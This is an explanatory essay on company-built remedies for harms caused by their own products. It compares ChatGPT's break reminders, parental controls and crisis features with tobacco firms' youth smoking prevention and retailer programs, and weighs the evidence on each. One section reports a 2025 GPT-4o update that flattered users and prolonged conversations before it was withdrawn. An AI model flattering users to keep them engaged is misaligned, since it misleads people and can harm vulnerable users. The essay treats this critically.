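# When AI companies build the remedies for harms their own products cause

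## What are company-built remedies, and why does it matter who builds them?

A company-built remedy is a program, tool or product change that a company makes to reduce a harm its own product causes or worsens. Tobacco companies ran campaigns against youth smoking while they sold cigarettes, and social media companies added time limits to their own apps. Companies that sell AI chatbots now build parental controls, break reminders, crisis messages and software that checks for signs of distress. In each case, the company earns money from the same use that does the harm, which affects how much people should trust the remedy.

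The break reminder in OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, is a small example of a company-built remedy. OpenAI announced the reminder in *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) and began showing it as a pop-up during long sessions on 4 August 2025. After a short greeting, it reads, "You've been chatting a while — is this a good time for a break?" Its two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful", don't mention stopping. Teenagers now get a reminder after 90 minutes of use within a three-hour period, according to NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Launches ‘ChatGPT for Teens’ With New Youth Safety Protections* (2026).

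In the August 2025 post, OpenAI also said it judges success less by time spent or clicks than by whether people leave having done what they came for. It wrote that often "less time in the product is a sign it worked". But it also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, and it hopes satisfied users will subscribe. Time spent, return rate and daily active users are all common measures of engagement, meaning how often and how long people use a product, so OpenAI is playing down time spent while still tracking engagement through return rate.

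A ChatGPT subscriber pays the same fee for a short session as for a long one, and OpenAI pays for the computing power behind every answer. A reminder that ends a session therefore costs OpenAI little if the user returns the next day, but one that led people to open ChatGPT on fewer days would cost it more. Advertising ties income more closely to use, because OpenAI picks ads to suit the conversation in progress, and more conversations give it more places to put them. ChatGPT's ads reached an annualised revenue rate of $1 billion less than 200 days after their launch, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), and they help to pay for the free version.

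### User-side and product-side remedies

A user-side remedy leaves the product as it is and relies on users or parents to act. Education, warnings, time limits and parental controls all work this way. So do parental alerts, which notify a linked parent when a system flags a teenager's chat as showing serious danger, because the parent still has to respond. A product-side remedy changes what the product does for everyone it covers. The company might retrain the model, remove a feature or bar users below a certain age.

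Some remedies fall between the two. Age prediction software guesses from behaviour whether an account belongs to someone under 18. When it moves a suspected teenager to stricter settings, the change is product-side, but one of those settings may be a break reminder, which the teenager can dismiss. Where a remedy falls also depends a lot on the default, the setting a user gets without choosing anything. A time limit that starts switched on, with an off switch few people find, works much like a change to the product.

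The distinction follows one that the behavioural scientists Chater and Loewenstein (2023) drew for public policy in *The i-frame and the s-frame*. They separated remedies that help individuals cope within a system (the "i-frame") from those that change the system's rules (the "s-frame"). Both had spent much of their careers on the individual kind, and they concluded that they had been misled by its promise. Part of their evidence comes from the economists DellaVigna and Linos, who analysed all 126 trials run by two large American "nudge units", covering 23 million people. Nudges are small changes in how a choice is presented, such as a reworded letter. The average effect in these trials was 1.4%, compared with 8.7% in trials published in academic journals. Selective publication explained about 70% of the gap.

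Chater and Loewenstein went on to argue that corporations promote individual remedies while lobbying against systemic ones. They have since extended the argument in a book, *It's On You*, which Loewenstein discussed with Bittel in *Why Climate Change and the Obesity Epidemic Are Not Your Fault*. They do not claim that systemic remedies always work, since many fail and some backfire. Their argument also applies only loosely to chatbots, because they had mostly taxes and regulations in mind, whereas a company can retrain a model voluntarily and reverse the change a month later.

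AI companies' own writing about safety makes users partly responsible for it. De, Lima and Zou (2026), in *What is Safety?*, read 75 public documents from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude. The companies committed to testing and technical safeguards, but they also spread responsibility across users, governments and civil society. Google's policy on prohibited uses, for instance, sets out how users should behave. The documents were vague about who would be accountable for harm that had already happened. Because the study examines the companies' language, in documents from July 2025 or earlier, it cannot establish what the products do.

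### The conflict of interest

A company that builds a remedy benefits from being seen to act, because a visible tool reassures parents, legislators and perhaps juries. But the company may lose revenue if the remedy works. A tool that is easy to announce but has little effect on use provides the reassurance and protects the revenue, and a company can end up building one without anyone intending to.

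An episode from April 2025 shows most clearly how this can happen. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reconstructs it from interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Engineers had prepared several candidate updates to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and tested the best few on some users. People preferred the answers from one version, known inside the company as HH, and were more likely to come back daily when using it. The team responsible for the chatbot's tone objected that HH flattered users and prolonged conversations too much. OpenAI released it anyway, on a Friday. Users immediately complained about the flattery, and by Sunday the company had decided to withdraw it.

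Nobody in this account set out to harm users. OpenAI had a figure for how often users returned, but only an impression to support the objection. It had no finished test for sycophancy, the tendency of a model to tell people what they want to hear, although Anthropic had built one in 2022. A company's commercial interests can shape its safety decisions this early, by influencing what it chooses to measure.

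The quick withdrawal also supports the companies' side. Harm is bad for business when users notice and resent it, and OpenAI gave up a version that had done well on the company's own engagement figures. This incentive protects users less when the harm feels pleasant to them or falls on a small minority. The late March version that OpenAI restored was among the recent updates that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had called too sycophantic. It had gains in mathematics, science and coding that the company wanted to keep, and it became the default again for hundreds of millions of people.

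Users also resist remedies. *Friend or Tool?* (2025), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, says that friendliness drives engagement and revenue. When OpenAI released the less friendly GPT-5 in August 2025, users protested, and the company partly restored the previous model within 24 hours. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that in October the head of ChatGPT told staff the safer version was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

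A weak remedy can also do damage by easing the pressure for a stronger one. Chater and Loewenstein cite experiments in which telling people about a green-energy nudge lowered their support for a carbon tax. Support rose again once people learned how little the nudge would achieve. In Japan, researchers asked randomly chosen households to report their energy-saving actions, and those households were less supportive of a carbon tax than others. A meta-analysis, which pools many studies, also found a small negative effect on policy support. All this work concerns energy and the environment, so the idea that parental controls weaken support for rules on chatbots is a guess by analogy, though a reasonable one.

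Some researchers use the conflict of interest to judge the tools themselves. *Framing Responsible Design of AI for Mental Well-Being* (2026) argues that gentle break reminders appear insufficient to stop chatbots from displacing human contact or clinical care, particularly given their makers' financial interest in keeping users. That interest is a good reason to test the reminders, but it doesn't show whether they work. Child-safety experts who spoke to Bonifacic for *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) took the more defensible position that OpenAI must prove it can be trusted before such products get the benefit of the doubt.

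### What only the company can do

There is at least as much reason to let the company build the remedy as to be suspicious of it. Parents can limit a teenager's hours and schools can teach caution, but only OpenAI can change how ChatGPT answers someone who describes a delusion. It did so with GPT-5, which flattered less and pushed back more against delusional thinking. In October 2025, Common Sense Media, a non-profit that rates media for families, and psychiatrists at Stanford University compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o. The Stanford lab's director told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems and gave advice specific to the condition rather than a generic referral to a crisis hotline. A laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) also found a significant improvement in simulated crises. Both groups found gaps, however. The model missed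 harmful patterns that built up over a long conversation, and it still responded poorly to people who felt addicted to chatbots.

The company also holds the usage records. After GPT-5 came out, OpenAI's safety staff analysed a sample of conversations and estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, equivalent to about 560,000 people at the time. They also estimated that 0.15% of users seemed unusually attached to the chatbot. An outside researcher could not have produced either estimate without the company's help.

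But a company can have the records without looking at them. In the spring of 2025, OpenAI's investigators were searching for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but nobody was yet searching chats for psychological distress. Altman and his colleagues learned of the trouble partly from strange emails users sent them.

OpenAI also decides which figures the public gets. It publishes aggregated statistics on how people use its individual plans, for example in *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026). In October 2026 it said that teenagers average under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT and that fewer than 2% use it for more than three hours at a stretch (Geo News, *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*, 2026). If those figures are right, heavy use is rare. But the average reveals little about the heavy users a break reminder is meant for, and neither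 figure measures harm. Outsiders can judge a company's remedy, but for many questions they need the company's data.

### From a tool to a reduction in harm

Between the announcement of a tool and any fall in harm lie five questions, and a remedy can fail at each of them.

1. Does the tool exist as described? It may not, even when an industry has written the rule for itself. *What are the odds?*, a study of British video games, found poor compliance with the industry's own rule that companies disclose the chances of winning each prize in a "loot box", a paid-for random reward.
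2. Does it function? A parental alert has to recognise danger in a real teenager's wording, including late in a long chat.
3. Do people use it? The answer is the tool's uptake, the share of the people offered it who turn it on and keep it on.
4. Does it change behaviour? Someone who sees the break reminder can press "Keep chatting" every time.
5. Does harm fall? Answering this takes an outcome measure, a measure of the harm itself, such as self-harm or lost sleep. Counts of alerts sent measure activity. Shorter sessions are a change in behaviour, and they may bring no benefit if the user carries on with another company's chatbot.

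For a tool that exists and functions, a simple product gives a rough idea of its effect across all users:

share of harm averted = share offered the tool × share who turn it on × share who keep it on × reduction in harm for those users

Suppose a company offers a parental control to 80% of families with teenage users. Of those families, 10% turn it on, and half of these keep it on. Harm falls by 30% among the teenagers it then covers. The control therefore prevents 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.012, or 1.2%, of the harm. A 30% reduction would be a good result in a trial, but the control would still leave almost 99% of the harm in place.

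The control loses more of its effect because few families keep it than because it works imperfectly. If it removed all harm for the families who kept it, the total reduction in harm would rise only to 4%. If it stayed as imperfect as before but was switched on by default, so that 90% of families began with it and half of those kept it, the total would be 10.8%. A retrained model that reaches every user needs to cut harm by only 1.2% to match the original control. This reach is the main arithmetical advantage of product-side remedies, but it helps only if the retraining reduces harm.

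The method comes from public health. Glasgow, Klesges and colleagues (2006), in *Evaluating the impact of health promotion programs*, proposed multiplying a program's reach by its effectiveness. They compared two imaginary programs for smokers. Telephone counselling drew 80% of the smokers invited but had a modest effect, and it helped some kinds of smokers much more than others. Group sessions with medication drew 25% but worked far better. After deductions for unrepresentative participants, side effects and uneven results, the telephone program scored 0.03 and the group sessions 0.078, so wider reach does not guarantee a higher score. The ranking reversed when they scored how many clinics would adopt each program and deliver it properly. On that measure, the telephone program scored 0.22 and the group sessions 0.04.

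Glasgow and colleagues called their indices speculative and acknowledged that nobody can prove that multiplying the parts is the right way to combine them. For chatbots, the largest risk in multiplying is probably that it treats users as alike. The estimate of 1.2% is too high if the parents who turn on a control are mostly those whose children were in little danger, because the 4% of families who adopt and keep it may then account for only 1% of the harm. It is too low if worried parents of troubled teenagers adopt the control first.

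### What different studies can show

The reduction in harm is the hardest of these numbers to obtain. In a randomised trial, researchers assign the tool at random. With enough people, the two groups are alike on average in other respects, so the tool probably caused any later difference between them. Chater and Loewenstein warn that relying on such trials favours individual remedies, since researchers can send different letters to different taxpayers but can rarely give them different tax systems. Software companies avoid much of this problem. The test that favoured HH compared versions of the model among live users, and a company could compare a safer model with the current one the same way, measuring distress instead of return rate.

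In an observational study, researchers compare people who already differ in what they use or do. Such studies can cover very large numbers of people and rare harms, but the groups may have differed from the start. In 2025 research on ChatGPT, for example, OpenAI and MIT analysed conversations from 4,076 users and surveyed them, and recruited another 981 people for a second study, as described in Platformer's *How chatbots could spark the next big mental health crisis*. The people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have made them lonely, or lonely people may have used it more, and researchers cannot separate the two effects with this comparison alone.

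Studies of both kinds often report an odds ratio, which is the odds of an outcome in one group divided by the odds in another. If 100 of 1,000 teenagers with a tool are harmed, compared with 150 of 1,000 without it, the odds are 100 to 900 and 150 to 850, and the odds ratio is about 0.63. A ratio of 1 means the odds are the same in both groups, and a ratio below 1 means they are lower with the tool. The odds ratio differs from the ratio of risks, which here is 10% divided by 15%, or 0.67, but the two are close when the harm is rare. Researchers usually give a range around the estimate, and if it includes 1, the data are compatible with the tool having had no effect.

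## Did tobacco companies' youth smoking prevention programs work?

Nobody has shown that these programs worked. From the early 1980s, American cigarette companies paid for booklets, school lessons, shop signs and television advertisements that told young people not to smoke. The U.S. Surgeon General's *Preventing Tobacco Use Among Youth and Young Adults* (2012) reviewed these programs at length and found no evidence that they reduced youth smoking.

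People often confuse whether the programs worked with whether they did harm and why the companies ran them. Some studies link the companies' advertisements to stronger intentions to smoke, and one links them to more smoking. If the advertisements caused those differences, they did harm, but the evidence for this is fairly weak. There is strong evidence of the companies' motives, because their internal papers show that they wanted the programs to improve their image and head off new laws. Neither finding proves the other, since a company can do something useful for selfish reasons.

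### What the companies paid for

In 1984 the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying group, published a booklet called *Helping Youth Decide* with the National Association of State Boards of Education. It encouraged parents and children to talk and to make responsible decisions, but it gave no specific advice on preventing tobacco use. The association withdrew in 1988 after a growing conflict over content, and the Institute set up its own foundation to carry on. R.J. Reynolds, the maker of Camel, supplied schools with study guides called *Right Decisions, Right Now*. Its chief executive later testified that about 10,000 middle schools had them.

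Philip Morris, the maker of Marlboro, spent far more. It told a court that its youth prevention department had spent $657 million between 1998 and 2004, or about $100 million a year. By comparison, the large American cigarette companies together spent $15.1 billion on marketing in 2003. Philip Morris's television campaign "Think. Don't Smoke" ran from 1998 to 2002 and targeted children aged 10 to 14. In the advertisements, teenagers gave their reasons for not smoking. The Lawrence Journal-World's *Philip Morris campaign against teen smoking backfires, study finds* describes one in which a girl turns down a cigarette and goes on to earn a black belt in karate. A second campaign, "Talk. They'll Listen", ran from 1999 to 2006 and urged parents to discuss smoking with their children.

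Lorillard, a smaller company, ran "Tobacco Is Whacko if You're a Teen" in youth magazines and on cable channels such as MTV from 1999 to 2004, then switched to advertisements for parents. According to the U.S. Surgeon General, adolescents saw as much prevention advertising from Philip Morris and Lorillard between 1999 and 2003 as from all the state and national tobacco control programs.

The e-cigarette maker JUUL Labs tried a similar approach in 2018, offering school districts $10,000 to teach a pilot prevention curriculum, according to an *Evidence Brief* from the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Independent reviewers found that the curriculum never mentioned JUUL by name or discussed the industry's role in youth tobacco use. It included mindfulness exercises, though there was no scientific evidence that they prevent smoking.

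All of these were user-side remedies, unlike low-tar cigarettes, which were a change to the product.

The companies' programs also ignored the influence of tobacco advertising on children, the importance of parents setting an example by not smoking, and the facts about addiction and serious illness, according to a chronology that the Surgeon General drew on. *Distilling the curriculum*, an analysis of industry-funded lessons, noted that they instead repeated three themes: children smoke because of their friends and parents, smoking is for adults, and the law forbids it for minors.

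Philip Morris's chief executive, Mike Szymanczyk, defended this choice, testifying that teenagers already learned about the health risks at school, that such knowledge did not predict who would smoke, and that research pointed to friends and parents as the main influences. The evidence on persuasion mostly goes against him. In a 1996 study, DeBon and Klesges asked seventh-graders in Memphis to rate the approaches of two brochures, one from the Tobacco Institute and one from the American Lung Association. The pupils rated the association's approach as more effective on six of seven topics, including peer pressure, and preferred the Institute's only on the point that smoking was illegal for them. Pechmann and Reibling later found that, among ninth-graders in California, advertisements about serious health effects lowered intentions to smoke, while those with social themes generally didn't.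 Both studies measured opinions and intentions, not whether anyone went on to smoke.

### Shops that kept selling to minors

The retailer programs are the easiest to check, because researchers can send a teenager into a shop to try to buy cigarettes. In 1990 the Tobacco Institute launched "It's the Law", which gave shops stickers, badges and educational material about the ban on selling to minors. Two years later the Institute told state governors that it had distributed more than a million items.

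The U.S. Surgeon General collected the independent tests of the program. In 1991 DiFranza and Brown checked 156 Massachusetts shops and found only seven taking part. Six of those seven were willing to sell tobacco to teenagers, as were 131 of the other 149. Seven shops are too few for a fair comparison, but a later study of 480 attempted purchases, in 40 participating shops and 40 others, found that the participating shops were just as likely to make the sale.

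Another industry campaign, "We Card", began in 1995 with signs, training videos and calendars for working out a customer's age. Shops with We Card signs sold to minors about as often as shops without them, and significantly more often than shops with government signs. The last comparison may overstate the effect of the government signs, because shops that put them up may have been more careful to begin with. The similar sales rates in shops with and without We Card signs are harder to explain away.

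Philip Morris made the least use of the measure most likely to change behaviour, which was penalising shops financially. Under its program "Action Against Access", it promised to withhold the fees it paid for shelf space from retailers found to be selling to minors. Two years in, it had penalised 16 retailers and had not responded to lists of convicted shops from at least four states. An executive later testified that the company had withheld payments several hundred times, and she attributed the remaining gap in enforcement to states that had no system for reporting violations.

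### Did the advertisements for teenagers reduce smoking?

Television campaigns are harder to judge because the companies broadcast nationally and left no unexposed group for comparison. Wakefield, Terry-McElrath and colleagues (2006), in *Effect of televised, tobacco company*, relied on differences in exposure between 75 American media markets. They used television ratings to estimate how many of the companies' prevention advertisements the average young person in each market had seen over the previous four months, then matched these averages to school surveys of 103,172 pupils, carried out between 1999 and 2002. They adjusted for differences between pupils and places, local tobacco policies and other anti-smoking advertising.

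The companies' youth-targeted advertisements had almost no relation to pupils' beliefs about smoking, their intention to smoke or whether they smoked. One small exception was that intention to smoke was 3% stronger with each extra viewing. The exposure figures came from ratings, so the result doesn't depend on what pupils could remember.

In 2002 the health economist Matthew Farrelly and others compared Philip Morris's "Think. Don't Smoke" with "truth", a campaign that began in 2000. The American Legacy Foundation, an anti-smoking charity created under the 1998 settlement between tobacco companies and the states, ran "truth". Its advertisements attacked the industry. In one, teenagers dragged body bags in front of a cigarette company's office and held up posters giving the daily number of deaths from tobacco. The researchers analyzed surveys of roughly 9,000 people aged 12 to 17. Those who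 had seen the Philip Morris advertisements were more likely to intend to smoke in the next year. Those who had seen the "truth" advertisements were less likely to, though that difference was only marginally significant, as California Healthline's *Philip Morris Anti-Smoking Ads Do Not Work, Could Undermine Other Prevention Efforts* reported.

Surveys of this kind can't establish whether the advertisement or the intention came first. Davis, Farrelly and colleagues (2009), in *The Impact of National Smoking Prevention Campaigns on Tobacco-Related Beliefs*, therefore followed the same pupils over time. The study began in 2000 with 34,740 pupils in 83 schools, and 47% of the pupils completed all three survey rounds. In the second and third rounds, pupils reported how often they had seen each campaign in the past year. The researchers compared pupils who said "often" or more both times with pupils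 who said "rarely" or "never" both times. For each outcome, they included only pupils who had not shown it at the start.

| Outcome at the third survey | Odds ratio for high recall of "truth" | Odds ratio for high recall of "Think. Don't Smoke" |
|---|---|---|
| Intends to smoke soon | 0.48 | 1.76 |
| Expects to be smoking in five years | 0.62 | no significant association |
| Has not firmly decided against smoking | 0.78 | no significant association |
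| Smoked in the past 30 days | 0.75 | no significant association |
| Smoked on at least 20 of the past 30 days | 0.73 | no significant association |

Pupils who remembered the industry campaign well were more likely to say they would smoke soon, but no more likely to start. Among pupils who had never tried a cigarette and were not open to trying one, the campaign was associated with firmer anti-smoking attitudes. Their odds of giving the anti-smoking answer were about 40% higher on three of the seven attitudes measured. The campaign had virtually no effect among pupils already at risk. A campaign can earn good ratings yet prevent very little smoking if it mainly persuades children who weren't going to smoke.

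These results are weaker than the table suggests. The study began as an experiment in which the researchers matched communities and randomly assigned some to receive extra "truth" advertising. The extra broadcasts barely changed how many pupils said they knew the campaign, and they produced no significant differences in smoking outcomes between communities. The researchers then compared pupils by how much they recalled the campaigns, which had not been randomly assigned. More than half the pupils had dropped out of the study by the end, and smokers were among the most likely to leave, although the researchers weighted the remaining pupils to compensate. Only 997 pupils reported high recall of the industry campaign. For that campaign, only one of five measures of intention was significantly associated with recall, and there was no clear sign that the association grew stronger as recall increased.

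Children who dislike smoking may also pay more attention to anti-smoking advertisements and so recall them more often, which would make both campaigns look more effective than they were. This bias could account for some of the apparent success of "truth", but it can't explain why recall of the Philip Morris campaign was associated with a stronger intention to smoke. The opposite bias could explain that, for example if children who were curious about cigarettes were more likely to notice a cigarette company's advertisements. Davis and colleagues found that recall differed little between smokers and non-smokers, which makes a large bias in either direction less likely.

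The American Legacy Foundation had an interest in the outcome, too. It commissioned the 2002 study and employed one of the 2009 study's four authors. This matters more for the praise of "truth" than for the criticism of Philip Morris, because Wakefield and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about the industry's youth advertisements with different data and a different measure of exposure. The Surgeon General also reviewed seven studies in which researchers showed the advertisements to young people directly, and the industry's fared poorly in all seven.

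The "truth" campaign has a good but imperfect record. *Smoking Initiation Among Young Adults in the United States and Canada, 1998-2010*, a systematic review, cites an estimate that the campaign may have kept as many as 450,000 young people from starting to smoke between 2000 and 2004. *Exploring How Exposure to Truth and State-Sponsored Anti-Tobacco Media Campaigns* used a later national sample of young adults and found no lasting association between exposure to the campaign and smoking one and two years later. The paper suggests that the effects may fade, or that advertisements for teenagers do less for people aged 19 and 20.

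Philip Morris disputed the criticism. It ran an advertisement only if more than 90% of the adults and children who tested it agreed that it clearly told people not to smoke. Even in the foundation's own surveys, 70% to 80% of young people said the company's advertisements would probably or definitely persuade a friend not to smoke. The Lawrence Journal-World reported that Howard Willard, who ran youth smoking prevention at the company, pointed to government figures in which the share of high school students who had smoked in the past month fell from 36.4% to 28.5% in five years. He thought the company's advertisements had contributed.

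The programs may have worked, but we can't tell from these figures. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, an advocacy group, noted that cigarette prices, smoke-free rules, limits on marketing and state prevention programs also helped to bring youth smoking down. The 90% test measured whether people understood the message, but Philip Morris's tests didn't measure whether young people started smoking. *Association Between The Real Cost Media Campaign and Smoking Initiation Among Youths* (Farrelly, Duke and colleagues, 2017) did measure this for "The Real Cost", a campaign run by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The study, which was also observational, followed 5,185 young people and found that exposure to the campaign was associated with lower odds of starting to smoke.

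### Did the advertisements for parents do harm?

The main evidence of harm concerns the advertisements that told parents to talk to their children. In the study by Wakefield and colleagues, each extra viewing by pupils in grades 10 and 12, who are mostly 15 to 18 years old, went with less healthy answers on four measures. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals:

- seeing smoking as harmful: odds ratio 0.93 (0.88 to 0.98)
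- approving of smoking: 1.11 (1.03 to 1.20)
- intending to smoke in future: 1.12 (1.04 to 1.21)
- having smoked in the past 30 days: 1.12 (1.04 to 1.19)

If 25% of older pupils in a typical market had smoked in the past month, an odds ratio of 1.12 would raise that to about 27%. That is a large effect for one extra viewing of a 30-second advertisement.

Cheryl Olson thought the reported effect was too large to believe. She was a public health researcher who advised Philip Morris on its brochures for parents and its guide to quitting, though not on its television advertisements. In *An Insider's View of Philip Morris' Anti-Smoking Campaign*, she pointed out that the average exposure was only 1.13 parent-targeted advertisements in four months. Children watched about three hours of television a day, so the advertisements took up roughly 26 millionths of their viewing time. She also argued that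 with such a large sample the researchers should have used 99% confidence intervals, which are wider and so make chance findings less likely.

Her point about statistics does little to weaken the findings. Widened to 99%, all four published intervals would still narrowly exclude 1, although the first two come so close that rounding could change that. Her point about exposure is much stronger. If the average pupil saw about one advertisement, one extra viewing means nearly doubling the exposure, and a market where young people saw twice as many probably differed in other ways, perhaps in which programs families watched. Every pupil in a market also received the same estimated exposure for a given period, so the study compares 75 places over four years and has less information than 103,172 pupils would suggest.

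The researchers' side can partly answer this with a 2005 study that used the same method. According to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, the study found that young people who saw more advertising from state anti-smoking programs were more likely to see smoking as harmful. The method evidently doesn't make all anti-smoking advertising look bad, though it may still give a misleading result for a single campaign.

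It is at least plausible that the programs did harm. Critics had warned since the early 1990s that describing smoking as an adult choice could make it more tempting to teenagers by marking it as forbidden. Older teenagers are the most likely to react that way, since they are close to adulthood and may resent instruction, and the adverse associations appeared in this group. Philip Morris tested its youth advertisements on 10- to 14-year-olds and on parents, but not on 15- to 17-year-olds.

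The advertisements may also have made young people more sympathetic to tobacco companies. In a California study that the Surgeon General reviewed, people aged 14 to 17 who saw industry prevention advertisements had more sympathy for the companies than those who saw "truth" advertisements or ones about drunken driving. They agreed more, for instance, that cigarette companies get too much blame for young people smoking. Another study, cited in the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Big Surprise* (2023), found that young people who recalled "Think. Don't Smoke" held more favourable views of cigarette companies, and that these views grew even after the campaign ended. Distrust of the industry appears to protect teenagers from starting to smoke, so more sympathy could make some of them more likely to start. No study has followed one group of teenagers from seeing an advertisement to liking the company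 to smoking.

The Surgeon General concluded in 2012, in a passage the CDC quotes, that the industry's programs "have not provided evidence that they are effective at reducing youth smoking". The passage adds that internal papers and published studies indicate the programs are "ineffective or serve to promote smoking among youth". The first conclusion is well supported. Most of the evidence for the second supports "ineffective", while the claim that the programs promoted smoking depends heavily on one set of market comparisons and on answers about intentions to smoke.

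### What the companies wanted from the programs

The companies' purpose is much better documented than the programs' effects, because lawsuits in the 1990s forced the companies to release internal papers. Landman, Ling and Glantz (2002), in *Tobacco industry youth smoking prevention programs*, analysed nearly 500 of these documents. In a confidential presentation from the early 1980s, the Tobacco Institute suggested that a program to discourage adolescents from smoking "might prevent or delay further regulation of the tobacco industry".

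In the mid-1980s, the Tobacco Institute asked its lobbyists to rate the programs as legislative tools. In 1991, Philip Morris planned to judge its youth initiatives by whether legislators introduced and passed fewer restrictions on its sales and marketing, and whether they passed laws favourable to the industry, according to *Tobacco industry youth anti-smoking programs designed to promote the industry, study shows* (2002), a summary by the University of California, San Francisco, where two of the researchers worked. Landman and colleagues found detailed assessments of the programs' public relations and legislative results, but no industry study of whether they reduced youth smoking.

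The companies then used the programs as they had planned. In 1996 Philip Morris executives discussed placing advertisements for "Action Against Access" where legislators would be sure to see them. The same year, the Tobacco Institute argued that federal limits on cigarette advertising near schools were unnecessary because "We Card" was already making a measurable difference. The retailer programs also gave the industry a network for opposing local rules. A confidential 1992 Institute report described paying allies among convenience stores to report new local tobacco rules and help fight those the Institute considered unreasonable, and described "It's the Law" as helpful to that work. In several states, legislators friendly to the industry introduced youth access bills that would have stopped towns from passing stricter rules than the state's.

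Evaluations could be missing from the files even if the companies carried them out, because researchers can read only the papers that survived and came out in court, and Philip Morris destroyed some e-mails about its prevention programs. Landman and colleagues were also open opponents of the industry, who argued that tobacco companies should not run or fund such programs. Still, the companies had good reason to present any favourable evaluation when they were defending themselves at trial. Between 1992 and 2002 their witnesses testified about money spent, schools reached, shop kits distributed and children who understood the message, but they didn't describe any substantial evaluation showing that fewer children smoked.

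Carolyn Levy, who directed youth smoking prevention at Philip Morris, told a court that the company wanted to help children never start smoking. When a lawyer asked whether she meant never or only before the age of 18, she replied, "I mean never until they are adults", when, in her view, they could make a free choice.

This was a narrower aim than that of public health campaigns, which try to keep people from ever smoking. But most smokers start in adolescence, so if a program had kept everyone from smoking until 18, the industry would probably have lost many lifelong customers. Levy said she raised this with Szymanczyk when he offered her the job, and that they looked each other in the eye and agreed it was okay if the market shrank.

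There is no way to know how sincere they were. Other witnesses gave a commercial reason for wanting fewer underage smokers. David Townsend, a chemist at R.J. Reynolds, testified that illegal sales to minors led regulators to restrict how companies marketed to adults. This gave companies a real incentive to reduce underage smoking, but appearing to act could be enough to avoid the restrictions.

Some of the people involved wanted the programs to help. Olson wrote that she was proud of the material she had worked on, and that part of the advisers' job was to watch for unintended harm. She believed that a company voluntarily spending hundreds of millions of dollars should have independent researchers review the content. To show the project's reach, she cited the 70 million parent brochures Philip Morris had distributed, but her account includes no measure of the programs' effects.

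### When the companies promoted someone else's program

By the late 1990s, critics had been telling the companies for years that their school materials didn't work. The manufacturers Philip Morris and Brown & Williamson responded by paying schools to adopt Life Skills Training, a course that Gilbert Botvin of Cornell University had developed with public research money. It taught children to handle peer pressure, anxiety and low self-esteem. Earlier studies had found that it reduced smoking, and in 1997 the CDC named it one of two school programs that worked. Paying to spread a remedy backed by independent evidence appears to be what a responsible company should do.

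*Avoiding “Truth”* (Mandel, Bialous and Glantz, 2006) describes a 1999 Philip Morris slide that listed the company's low credibility as a problem. The proposed solution was to move youth smoking prevention away from campaigns that exposed the industry's behaviour, as California's did, and towards "positive youth development", in which the industry could be a partner. Life Skills Training suited this aim because only three of its 12 units dealt mainly with tobacco, and the unit on advertising did not cover the industry's history of marketing to children. The other program on the CDC's list, Project TNT, dealt only with tobacco and cost $16 a pupil, compared with $42 for Life Skills Training.

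An industry task force had budgeted around $10 million for the project, including $5.8 million to influence decision-makers and about $3.3 million to train teachers. Philip Morris and Brown & Williamson went ahead without the other companies and hired a public relations firm, APCO, to persuade schools. The two companies also hoped that states would later pay for the course with money from the 1998 settlement, which states could otherwise have spent on campaigns like "truth".

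The two companies deserve some credit for paying for an evaluation that measured smoking. The firm they hired, Interactive Inc., followed three groups of sixth-graders: 1,985 who took the course in 24 states; 2,452 in West Virginia, which had adopted it statewide; and 547 who didn't take it. After the first year, pupils who took the course knew more about what smoking does to the body, but their decision-making skills had fallen and more of them were smoking. After the second year, 12% of the national group and 11% of the West Virginia group had smoked in the past month.

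Children smoke more as they get older, so the course might have slowed the rise in smoking even though it didn't prevent it. The study included a group that hadn't taken the course, but Interactive didn't make the comparison because, it said, those pupils were demographically different. Mandel and colleagues found the figures in an appendix to the first-year report. Monthly smoking was 7% in the national group and 6% in the comparison group, which is no meaningful difference. This doesn't support the program, but with only 547 pupils in the comparison group, the study could easily have missed a benefit of about a percentage point.

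Internally, one of the Philip Morris executives responsible called the lack of control groups the most important methodological issue in the evaluation. After the second year, Interactive wrote that it needed the third year's data before it could draw conclusions about outcomes. Mandel and colleagues could not find a third-year report. The companies offered matching grants for a fourth year anyway, in December 2001. By 2007 Philip Morris had given schools more than $37 million for Life Skills Training, and it reported on its website that more than a million pupils had taken part.

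## Did company remedies for cigarettes, alcohol, gambling and opioids reduce harm?

Few of these remedies have been shown to reduce harm. Slogans and optional limits have shown almost no benefit. Changes to the products had larger effects but did not always reduce harm. Low-tar cigarettes produced less tar in machine tests, but smokers' risk of disease stayed much the same. A crush-resistant version of the painkiller OxyContin reduced misuse of the drug, but some users switched to heroin.

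### Low-tar cigarettes

In the 1950s researchers linked smoking to lung cancer and found that painting tobacco tar on the backs of mice caused tumours. Many smokers quit, but most were unable or unwilling to. Manufacturers added filters and began lowering the tar in the smoke, and health officials encouraged them. In 1966 the US Public Health Service concluded that cigarettes with less tar and nicotine would probably do less harm, according to *Cigarettes Butts and the Case for an Environmental Policy* (2009). Changing the cigarette was a sensible remedy given what people knew at the time.

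The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, had a method for measuring tar in which a machine took a two-second puff of 35 millilitres once a minute until the cigarette had burned down to a set length. Tobacco industry researchers had chosen those puff settings arbitrarily in the 1930s.

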